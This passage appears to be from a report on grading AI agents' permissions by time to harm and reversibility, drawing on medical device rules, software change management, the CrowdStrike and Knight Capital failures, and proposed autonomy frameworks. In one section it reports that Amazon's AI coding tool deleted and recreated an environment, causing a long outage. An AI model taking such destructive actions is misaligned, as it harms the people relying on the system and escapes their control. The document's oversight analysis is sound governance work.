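The more practical change is for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA still regards such software as a device, but no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions doesn't benefit because it fails Criterion 4. DLA Piper (2026) points out that FDA can later withdraw this leniency for one product or a whole category. FDA could therefore start enforcing the requirements if the software turned out to be unsafe.

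Neither version defines "time critical", and regulators do not always agree on what it covers. In the guidance, FDA says that software that helps people with diabetes calculate an insulin dose before a meal supports a time-critical decision. In 2014, IMDRF described the same software in nearly the same words but put it in Category II because treatment is not normally time critical. Both views are reasonable, since diabetes does its damage over years but a large overdose of insulin can be dangerous within hours. IMDRF considered the urgency of the disease, while FDA considered the urgency of the dosing decision. An organization that asks its staff how urgent an action is should therefore specify whether it means how soon the underlying problem causes harm or how soon a wrong action could.

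These rules still allow software for urgent uses. A program that detects strokes may be valuable because it is fast, just as an automatic brake is. But its maker cannot avoid FDA's requirements on the grounds that a doctor sees the alert.

### A hip implant that failed slowly

The rules described so far treat a product as riskier when it can cause harm quickly. The EU's rules for devices that enter the body also treat long use as a risk. They distinguish transient use (normally less than 60 minutes), short-term use (up to 30 days) and long-term use (more than 30 days). A urinary catheter is in class I, IIa or IIb depending on how long it is used. Makers cannot lower the class by telling patients to swap the catheter for an identical one every few weeks, because the rules count immediate replacement as continuous use.

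Contact duration measures how long a patient is exposed to a device, not how soon the device could cause harm. A catheter can injure someone in its first minute, but a device that stays in the body, such as a hip implant, has more time to cause infection, wear out or shed material.

The ASR hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, had a metal ball that turned in a metal cup. DePuy began selling it outside the US in 2003, when the EU still had hip replacements in class IIb. The EU moved them to class III from September 2007, after thousands of patients had received the implant. FDA cleared a version for the US in 2005 because it was substantially equivalent to hips already on sale, a route that did not require a clinical trial. Metal-on-metal hips were nominally in class III, the highest US class, but FDA did not close this route to them until 2016, so the high class did not produce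 the evidence that patients might have expected.

The warning came from registries, which record joint replacements nationwide and track how many patients need another operation. Australia's registry reported an unusually high failure rate in 2007, and DePuy withdrew the implant there in December 2009. The registry for England and Wales then found that about 12% of patients with one version and 13% with the other needed a second operation within five years. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% within ten years. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010, by which time about 93,000 patients had received one. At those rates, more than 11,000 would have needed another operation within five years.

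Removing a hip implant does not always reverse the harm it has caused. As the surfaces of metal-on-metal implants rubbed together, they released cobalt and chromium particles, and in some patients the body's reaction destroyed the surrounding muscle and bone. Removing the implant stopped the release of metal but did not bring the tissue back. In 2009, surgeons in Oxford reported on 53 patients who had needed another operation on a metal-on-metal hip, not necessarily an ASR. Among the 16 whose implants had caused masses of inflamed tissue, half had major complications after the second operation, compared with 14% of the others. The 16 also scored an average of 21 out of 48 for pain and movement, where higher is better, compared with 40 for patients who had needed the operation because of a fracture.

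A rule based only on urgency and removability would have treated this implant leniently, because the harm took years to appear and surgeons could take the implant out at any time. The slow onset did create a chance to intervene, since three years passed between the Australian warning and the worldwide recall, but DePuy kept selling the implant for most of that time.

### What carries over to agents

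Device rules can treat permanence as part of severity because a maker usually has little control over how well a hospital can repair a mistake. A shop has much more control, since it can buy better backups or delay its emails. In the formula for expected loss, these steps raise q, the chance of undoing a mistake in time, without changing H, the harm if nobody undoes it. If the shop combined q and H in a single grade, it could not tell whether to improve its backups or take away the tool.

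A device also has a fixed intended use, which its maker states before selling it, while an agent's uses are open-ended. If a product has several uses, IMDRF assigns it the category of the most dangerous one. If the shop applied this rule to its whole agent, looking up a delivery date would require the same approval as erasing every customer record. The shop should therefore grade tools or individual actions, as permission tiers do.

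Even a single tool can be too open-ended to grade. An email tool, for example, can send a customer a thank-you note or someone else's address. The shop can limit who receives the emails and give the agent access only to the orders of the customer it is answering. The tool then has something close to an intended use, and the shop can estimate the worst harm a mistake would cause.

Devices and agents differ most in who assesses the product and on what evidence. For a high-risk device, the maker must provide evidence before sale, and a regulator or other outside body assesses it. The company that deploys an agent usually sets the permissions itself, often without any evidence about its own customers and orders, and it also gets the savings from fewer approvals. It can add a new tool in an afternoon. IMDRF advises device makers to reassess the category whenever a software change alters the product's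 stated use. A shop could easily do the same by reviewing its tiers whenever it adds a tool or connects the agent to new data.

FDA's fourth condition applies almost unchanged to approval gates, which are safeguards only if the reviewer has the time and information to reach an independent judgement. For a $200 refund, the request should show the order, the customer's complaint, the reason for the amount and anything the agent could not find. FDA also warns against information overload, so the most important facts should come first. If an employee has ten seconds to approve a refund that takes two minutes to check, the shop should treat the refund as unreviewed when estimating the expected loss.

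IMDRF advises makers to categorise software before adding safeguards, whereas the shop's tiers take safeguards such as the sales alert into account. There is a good case for recording the grade both with and without safeguards. If the alert fails on a Saturday night, the software can then switch price changes to the stricter tier without waiting for someone to work out which tier that is.

Registries are also worth copying, because one user rarely sees enough cases to recognise a pattern. A surgeon who had implanted 20 ASR hips could expect two or three to fail within five years, which might have looked like bad luck. Similarly, if 1% of an agent's account closures are mistakes, a shop where it closes 50 accounts has a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. A developer that collected reports from a thousand such shops could expect to hear of about 500 mistakes, if the shops noticed and reported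 them all.

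## How software teams decide which changes need approval

Medical devices are classified before they go on sale, but software teams have to make similar decisions every day because they keep changing systems that customers already use. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 per firm. Change management is the process of deciding who must approve such changes, how to introduce them and what to do if they fail. It resembles sorting an AI agent's permissions into tiers, and companies have done it long enough to learn some of the ways it goes wrong.

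### Why changes cause outages

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, separates two risks in releasing new software (Brooker, 2022). The first is that the installation goes wrong, for example because someone misses a machine. The second is that even correctly installed software meets conditions that no test included, and a new part can change how the whole system behaves. Suppose an online shop adds a delivery calculator that gives correct answers but takes two seconds longer than the old one. Nobody notices on a quiet day, but during a sale unfinished orders pile up until the checkout stops responding.

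In the FCA's sample, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. Changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers, but 24% of those that firms rated highly severe.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three types. A standard change is routine, low in risk and well documented, such as giving a new employee an email account. Someone approves the procedure once, and staff then repeat it without asking again. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. A change advisory board, a group of technical and business staff who meet regularly to review proposals, often approves large ones. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, usually to end an outage or close a security hole, so a few people approve it quickly and some of the usual checks may be shortened.

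For the shop, rebuilding the product search every night would be a standard change, moving to a new payment provider would be a normal change, and repairing a checkout that rejects every card would be an emergency change.

Standard changes are most like the actions an agent may take without asking, but their approval covers a fixed procedure. Permission to "change prices" is much broader, since the agent chooses the product and the amount. Permission to take 20% off a listed set of clearance items every Friday would be closer to a standard change.

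In the FCA's data, firms made nearly 68,000 changes that they classed as major, and 3.8% of these caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate, despite stricter reviews. Major changes are more complex and might have failed more often without those reviews, so the higher rate doesn't show that the reviews were useless. But advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

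An operator can tell little about whether an approval gate works from its approval rate alone, and has to look at which changes it stopped. Suppose a board rejects ten changes in 100, and 3.8% of the other 90 cause an incident. If all ten rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board caught about three quarters of the harmful changes. If it rejected changes at random, it caught about a tenth. A board that rejects nothing can still help if teams prepare more carefully for its meetings.

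Surprisingly, only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident. The FCA suggests that staff may have been more careful, or that firms didn't record a new incident when one was already open for the same problem. If the second explanation is right, the true figure is higher.

### One-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, divided decisions into two kinds in his letter to shareholders for 2015. Some are consequential and nearly impossible to reverse, and he called these one-way doors. He advised making them slowly, after consulting others. Most decisions are two-way doors, which can be reversed, and he thought a capable person or small group should make them quickly. His main worry was that large companies use the slow process for both kinds and stop experimenting.

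Bezos's distinction between one-way and two-way doors is popular because it's easy to remember and corrects a real tendency to require too much approval. But he defines a one-way door as both consequential and irreversible, so it's unclear how to treat actions that are irreversible but trivial, such as sending a thank-you email with a typo. The distinction also ignores how quickly harm occurs. Changing the coffee machine's price is a two-way door, however fast the shop loses money.

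A change that is reversible when it is made can also become irreversible later. Amazon's engineers are aware of this, and they use the idea of "one-way doors", or decisions that are hard to reverse, more as design advice than as a way to sort decisions. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a company tenet to avoid one-way doors at every stage of building software, including its release.

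### A release at Amazon, step by step

The engineer Clare Liguori described Amazon's automated releases in a 2020 article, which AWS (2021) included in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency. Before approving new code, a teammate reviews it and considers whether it has enough tests, whether existing alarms would detect a fault, and whether the team could safely restore the old version. After this approval, normally nobody approves the change again or watches its release.

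Software then builds the program and tests its parts in isolation. It then installs the new version in a series of test environments, the last of which resembles the live service as closely as possible and has the same alarms. The change reaches customers only after these steps, and it does so in waves. A region here is a group of Amazon data centres in one part of the world.

| Stage | Where the new version runs | Minimum observation period |
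|---|---|---|
| First machine | One machine or a similarly small unit, with at most 10% of local requests | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One busy region | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Each wave starts with one machine, followed by an hour's wait. The software then typically replaces no more than a third of a region's machines at once. If the first region handles 1% of the world's requests, a fault on its first machine affects at most one request in 1,000 worldwide.

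Throughout the process, a program monitors the service for errors, slow responses and overloaded machines. If an alarm goes off, the program reinstalls the previous version, often before the engineer on call starts to respond. The first machine needs separate alarms because even a serious fault there barely affects the average for the whole service.

A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. The machines could deploy it much faster, but the delay is useful because it serves as a test of the change. Under an earlier process, according to AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery*, code took 16 days on average to reach customers, and almost 14 of those days were spent waiting for people to start builds, installations and tests. Nobody learned anything about the change during most of that time.

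Teams also avoid releasing at night, on weekends and on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond, and many avoid Fridays. An urgent fix still passes through every stage, but the waits can be shorter. Some of the company's most experienced engineers have to examine it, the team keeps the change as small as possible, and people watch it go out.

### How long to watch

The observation period, which engineers call "bake time", depends on how long a fault takes to show. If a fault appears after the software has moved on to the next wave, the wait was too short:

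observation period > time until the fault has a visible effect + time for the alarm to react

Staged rollout applies time to harm directly, except that the relevant interval ends at the first sign of harm an alarm can detect, which may come well before the first serious damage. The team lets a little harm reach a few customers so that it can see the problem before it becomes serious.

Suppose a new version slowly fills a machine's memory. Memory use starts at 40% and rises by two percentage points an hour, so the machine crashes after 30 hours. By then, the version has passed the 12-hour wait in the first region and could be running in several others. An alarm set at 60% would catch the fault after ten hours, before the wait ends. Better alarms can replace longer waits, provided that someone has guessed what kind of fault to look for.

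Some faults stay hidden because few customers trigger them. Amazon's software can therefore wait for a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time, and Liguori gives the example of 100 requests to one function. But 100 requests have only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one request in 1,000. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 requests. A busy region might handle that many in a second and a quiet one in a day, which is one reason to wait longest in the quiet first region. The waits can be shorter in later waves because those have more traffic and the change has already passed the earlier ones.

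### When a rollback is safe

Reinstalling the old version helps only if the old version still works. AWS found that the most common obstacle is a change in how programs store or exchange data. Suppose the shop's software has always stored prices in dollars, and a new version stores them in cents, so the price of the $200 coffee machine is saved as 20000. If the shop then goes back to the old version, the website will offer the machine for $20,000.

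Amazon avoids this by splitting a change of data format into two releases. The first version can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once every machine has it, the team waits, usually for a few days, and then releases a second version that writes the new format. If the second version fails, the team can return to the first, which can read both formats. The team waits before the second release because afterwards it can no longer safely return to the original software, which cannot read data in the new format.

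Small changes can cause the same difficulty. In another AWS example, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds. During the release, servers still on the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the others as failed and close the connection. Each version works on its own, and the fault appears only when they run together.

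Since such problems are hard to spot by reading code, AWS tests rollbacks as well as upgrades. Its engineers install the new version on half of a test system, then on all of it, and then return to the old version in the same stages. One such test missed a fault because the test environment had only one server for each service, so the two versions never ran side by side. The state after a rollback may also differ from the state before the release, according to a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database that Willison (2022) quotes. A shop that relies on backups to correct its agent should practise restoring one for the same reason.

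### What the DORA survey found about approval boards

Amazon relies on a colleague's review and automated checks, while many other companies require approval from outside the team. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google Cloud research programme that studies how organisations build and run software, compared the two approaches in *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019).

Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey. The researchers sorted their teams into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach customers, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Respondents whose organisation required an external board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. Those who clearly understood their approval process, regardless of its type, were 1.8 times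 as likely to be in the highest group.

The first result is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems, because two of the four measures concern speed. Waiting for a board takes time, so boards would push teams towards the lowest group even if they prevented some failures. More importantly, DORA also looked for a link between formal approval and a lower failure rate, and found no evidence of one. It did find support for the idea that more approvals slow releases down, which leads teams to bundle more changes into each release, and that these larger releases fail more often.

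A survey at a single point in time cannot establish that boards cause any of this, so the report's statement that adding heavier approvals "will make things worse" is stronger than its evidence. A company may set up a board because it has frequent outages. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and acquaintances, so the sample probably favours people who already like its methods. The survey's lowest group reported that 46% to 60% of changes failed, far above the FCA's 1.6%. Part of the gap may arise because DORA counted any change that degraded the service and needed fixing.

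The FCA used firms' data on actual changes and also found that smaller, more frequent releases were associated with fewer incidents. These data don't share the survey's sampling problem, but they don't make it any easier to separate cause from effect. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had more success, so its findings don't imply that oversight is pointless.

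*Streamlining change approval*, by the research programme DORA, recommends having teammates review individual changes, automating checks, and singling out high-risk changes for more scrutiny. It warns that a board far removed from the work may not understand what it is approving, and that treating all changes equally takes attention away from those that need it. This supports the case for tiers, and adds that the reviewer's knowledge matters as much as the number of reviews. The law sometimes limits how teams can approve changes. According to *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), this EU law, which shares the research programme's initials, requires financial firms to divide duties between people when they change their systems. The research programme argues that a teammate's review can meet this kind of rule.

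### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its Falcon software a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required Falcon to examine a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing item, and because it runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

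The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never had to read it, and the tests didn't cover it either. The program that checked new files was written on the assumption that all 21 items would be available. Four earlier releases of this kind had gone well, which CrowdStrike cites as one reason it trusted the new one.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). That was quick for a fault of this kind, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were already repeatedly crashing and restarting. Some downloaded the corrected file after a restart. Others crashed before they could, so someone had to remove the faulty file by hand, and an encrypted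 computer could also need a recovery key. If half of the 8 million needed 15 minutes of work each, the repairs took a million hours of labour.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release. Reaching that point took roughly 200 times as long as withdrawing the release. Withdrawing it stopped further damage but repaired almost nothing, because the damage had cut off the channel that would have delivered the repair.

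The company released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These files skipped that process because CrowdStrike treated them as configuration data instead of code and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. Neither reason justified the exception in this case. Configuration data can stop a program just as code can, which is why Amazon sends both through the same stages. And the file was a routine update meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour would probably have done little harm.

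A trial of the faulty file on a few hundred varied machines would very likely have revealed the problem well within an hour, because machines crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, with an observation period after each one, and lets customers decide when and where they receive them.

### Knight Capital: when undoing the change made it worse

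Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. On 27 July it began installing the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. By contrast, *Change management*, the procedure used by the open-source payments project Mojaloop, requires a second person to be involved in every change.

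The eighth server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller orders and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares traded and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. When marked orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started trading and kept trading after it had bought or sold enough. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

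While the trading continued, Knight's staff looked for the cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the marker. Power Peg therefore started on them as well, and the losses grew.

Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first response to a fault, and Amazon's software does it automatically. It failed at Knight because the company restored the old code on its servers but left the orders as they were, a combination no one had tested. Disconnecting the system from the market before looking for the fault would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned.

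Starting at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. Knight also had not connected its financial limits to anything that could stop an order. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but someone watching a screen had to know that number. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

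Releasing the code over several days did not help either, because the programme that would use it had not yet opened. An observation period is informative only if the software is in real use. Amazon's minimum number of requests guards against this mistake.

### Amazon's rules for AI-assisted changes

AI tools have made it much quicker to write and carry out changes, and Amazon has had to reconsider who approves them. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that AWS had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after its AI programming tool, Kiro, deleted and recreated an environment. According to an anonymous article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, Amazon attributed this and a second incident to "user error, not AI", then required a colleague's review for all access to live systems.

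In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning a wide scope of impact. According to the note, "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors, and safeguards for new uses of AI were not fully established. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

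Amazon's public account gives AI a smaller role. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the company called the meeting "part of normal business". Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that, according to Amazon, only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and its cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty code written by AI. The two accounts are compatible if "AI-assisted" includes changes that a person made on an AI tool's advice, but they suggest different remedies. Better tests might have caught bad code, but a reviewer needs to know the system well enough to doubt bad advice, which is a reason to ask someone senior.

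Amazon's reported rule sorts changes by who made them and how, whereas ITIL sorts them by risk and urgency. Amazon is assuming that p, the chance of a mistake in the expected-loss formula, is higher when a less experienced engineer uses AI. That is plausible, but the rule doesn't depend on how far a mistake would spread or whether anyone could undo it. A junior engineer needs senior approval for an AI-assisted correction to a help page, but a senior engineer apparently doesn't need it for an AI-assisted change to the checkout. The rule also gives more work to senior engineers, who have the least spare time, just as AI increases the number of changes. If approval fatigue sets in, the rule will do little except delay changes.

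### What an agent's actions lack

Automated release works because software has earlier versions to return to, tests that can run before release, and alarms that react within minutes. Most actions outside software have none of these. An agent's actions in a shop fall between the two.

| Action | Earlier version | Possible check beforehand | Possible alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a price | The old price | Compare it with what the shop paid | Unusual sales, within minutes |
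| Issue a refund | None once the money has arrived | Compare it with the order | Total refunds per hour |
| Delete a customer record | A backup, if one exists | Count the records affected | Number of deletions |
| Send an email | None | Confirm the recipient's address | Complaints, often days later or never |

Price changes are most like a software release. The shop could try a new price on one in ten visitors, watch sales for an hour and restore the old price automatically if an alarm goes off. A single email can't be released in stages, and no alarm detects whether a reply was tactless or contained someone else's address.

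The shop can grant the agent permission in stages. It might first let the agent answer 10% of its 400 daily messages without approval, which is 40 a day. If 1% of replies contain a serious mistake, it would take about 300 replies, or seven and a half days, to reach a 95% chance of at least one such mistake. If customers take up to three days to complain, the shop should wait nearly 11 days before giving the agent a larger share. An hour of observation, which is enough for Amazon's first machine, would cover only one or two replies.

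A successful trial is also weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a program. A software release puts the same code on every machine, so a fault that appears in one region will often appear in another. An agent writes a new reply to each customer, and 300 good answers about late deliveries are little evidence of how it would respond to a threat of legal action. The shop should therefore expand the agent's permission by type of message as well as by number of messages.

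A trial also goes out of date when the agent changes. The shop can keep old versions of its own instructions, but the model's supplier may update the model without the shop's involvement. Most firms in the FCA's review did not effectively track changes made by their suppliers, although changes caused 22% of the incidents at third parties. A shop that can choose a fixed version of the model should do so, and should treat a move to a new version as a release, starting again with 40 messages a day.

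## Proposed autonomy levels for AI agents

An autonomy level is a grade for how much a person takes part in an agent's decisions. One agent can run at two levels if, for example, a shop lets it answer 40 messages a day without approval and reviews its answers to the other 360. Researchers, industry groups and the Singapore government have published schemes for grading agents or their actions. Some schemes are based on the person's role and others on the danger of a mistake.

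### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after what the user does. In their example, the agent's model, its tools and the user's request stay the same at every level. The user asks the agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports | The user controls everything |
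| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan and divide the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice and preferences | Comment, request changes or pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject, and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
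| 5 | Observer | The agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report | Read the log or switch the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what it should contain. A level 4 agent has already chosen a short bulleted document and only asks the user to confirm.

The model and tools are the same in every row, which illustrates their view that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can keep a very capable agent at level 1 or 2, sometimes for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Someone learning a language, for example, needs to practise translating even if the agent would do it perfectly, but time to harm and reversibility would give no reason to involve that person.

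The user in this scheme doesn't have to be human. If one agent asks another to process refunds and approves each one, the second agent is at level 4 even though no employee sees the refunds. A shop that wants a person involved has to specify that separately.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" for agents. The developer would submit the agent for testing, with evidence that it never acts above a certain level. If the body's own tests confirmed this, the certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database could invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. Agents mostly lack the outside scrutiny that high-risk medical devices get, and certificates would provide some of it.

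To find an agent's level, the testers would first run it without a user, then increase the user's involvement each round until the agent reached a required success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, which can differ from how much it gets in use. Suppose the shop's agent issues refunds without asking and gets 90% of them right. If the required rate is 95%, the agent fails alone but passes once a person can reject bad refunds, so the test puts it at level 4, even though it still runs at level 5 in the shop. The result would usefully show that the refunds need a reviewer, but it reflects the agent's capability as well as its design.

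### Levels borrowed from cars

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) adapts the car industry's six levels of driving automation. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and offers the scheme as a starting point for discussion. At Level 0, the AI only gives information. People approve every action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3, the agent acts alone within set limits, such as a $1,000 cap on expenses. At Level 4, people only watch for anomalies, and at Level 5 the agent sets its own goals. Reavis considers Level 5 unfit for business use today.

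Reavis's level numbers don't match those of Feng and colleagues. At level 4, only the agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme waits for approval before consequential actions. A contract that limits an agent to "level 4" therefore has to specify the scheme.

Reavis also points out that a Level 3 agent poses very different risks depending on whether its actions are easy to reverse or involve moving money. A company therefore cannot judge how dangerous an agent is from its level alone. He suggests that a business owner could authorise a Level 1 agent, while a Level 4 agent should need an executive's signature. He raises the possibility of dropping an agent to Level 1 automatically during a security incident, much as the shop could tighten its tiers when the sales alert fails.

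### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI in September 2025, calls for more automated monitoring when an agent's actions have higher stakes or are harder to reverse. The need for monitoring also rises with the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own sequence of tools and remembers earlier sessions has more affordances than one that follows a fixed workflow. The report lists payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible.

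The grade determines how strong the monitoring is but does not specify who approves an action. An alert that arrives after an irreversible action can only limit further damage, so the report recommends checks before actions, during them, and across several steps. These checks may be hard to obtain. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that no mature infrastructure exists yet for monitoring agents at the scale companies use them. Srikumar was also the first author of the Partnership on AI report.

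### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework applies to an agent's entire use case, such as handling refunds. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that companies don't have to follow it but remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA's version 1.0 (January 2026) lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be: the field of use, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the range of possible actions, and reversibility. Three more affect how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, and exposure to external systems. Version 1.5 (May 2026) adds reliance on an outside supplier and the complexity of the whole system to the factors that affect likelihood. It also adds the warning about contracts and sales that applies to the $20 coffee machine. IMDA doesn't weight the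 factors, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

IMDA treats autonomy as a cause of risk, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. In a tier system, the risk assessment is supposed to determine how much autonomy the agent gets. A company can combine the two approaches by assessing the risk at a proposed level of autonomy and lowering the level if the risk is too high. IMDA describes four such levels by their degree of human involvement, based on the five roles of Feng and colleagues but without the consultant.

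Version 1.5 includes the example of Dayos, a business automation company that sorted its own IT support requests into tiers. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier where the agent works without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

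Dayos describes its first tier as fully reversible, but that tier includes requests for access to systems. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, an engineer can withdraw it, but by then the person may have copied files. A reviewer audits only a biweekly sample of these requests, so a mistake could go unnoticed for days. The person who made the request has to confirm the agent's solution, but an impostor would confirm it too.

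### Bahidika's four tiers

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) assigns each action a tier based on its stakes and reversibility, so one agent can move between tiers within a single task.

| Tier | Actions | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Auto | Low stakes and reversible | A log and occasional audits |
| 2: Notify | Medium stakes | An immediate notice, with the right to revoke the action |
| 3: Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person's approval beforehand |
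| 4: Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | A ban, or authorisation by several parties |

The company that deploys the agent assigns the tiers and has to document its reasons. It can judge reversibility by checking whether an action can be rolled back automatically, how long it can still be reversed, and whether outsiders can see it.

The definitions are too strict about trivial actions. Nobody can unsend a thank-you email, so the last row would forbid the agent from sending one. Bahidika's examples more sensibly put non-critical emails in tier 2.

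### A pilot on 177 incidents

Bahidika also tested the tiers on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. A snapshot from April 2026 contained 1,449 incidents. For 177 of them, annotators had recorded both how autonomous the system was and how much harm it did. Bahidika converted these ratings into tiers.

| Tier | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Auto | 121 | 68% |
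| 2: Notify | 9 | 5% |
| 3: Approve | 6 | 3% |
| 4: Forbid | 41 | 23% |

The pilot doesn't test the framework as Bahidika defines it, because the conversion uses autonomy and harm but leaves out reversibility. The conversion also assigns every incident with actual, tangible harm to tier 4, so the 23% is just the share of incidents in which such harm occurred. Someone setting permissions in advance would not have known which incidents would cause that harm.

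Of the 41 harmful incidents, 26 involved medium or high autonomy. Bahidika argues that these are the cases where a ban would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm. Bahidika says the other 15, which involved low autonomy, would have received only a notice, although the paper's conversion table also puts them in tier 4. Bahidika acknowledges that the estimate also assumes companies would enforce the tiers perfectly.

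The annotators agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 if two people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. For the tiers, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across the three pairs of annotators, although one pair had only eight incidents in common. The annotators rated autonomy and harm but not reversibility, so the pilot does not show whether two employees would agree on how reversible a refund is.

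Bahidika's counts suggest that a system's autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Tangible harm occurred in 15% of low-autonomy incidents, 41% of medium-autonomy incidents and 29% of high-autonomy incidents. These are shares of reported incidents, not of all uses of AI, and the medium group contains only 27 cases. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that each step up in autonomy adds danger regardless of what the system is doing.

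### What the proposals have in common

| Proposal | What it grades | Does reversibility count? | Does time count? | Who assigns the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | No | No | The developer, with an outside body certifying the maximum |
| Reavis | How closely people supervise a system | Not in the level, but it changes the risk at each level | Only in how fast people can stop a Level 4 agent | The company using the agent |
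| Partnership on AI | How much monitoring an agent needs | Yes, as one of three factors | Only in the demand for real-time detection | Whoever designs the monitoring |
| IMDA | The risk of a use | Yes, as one of five impact factors | As a general danger, not as a factor | The company using the agent |
| Bahidika | Each action | Yes, as one of two criteria | As the period for revoking an action | The company using the agent |

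Reversibility affects the grade in the three schemes that assess risk but not in the two that describe supervision. The supervision schemes grade by the person's role, which is the same whether that person is approving a draft or a payment.

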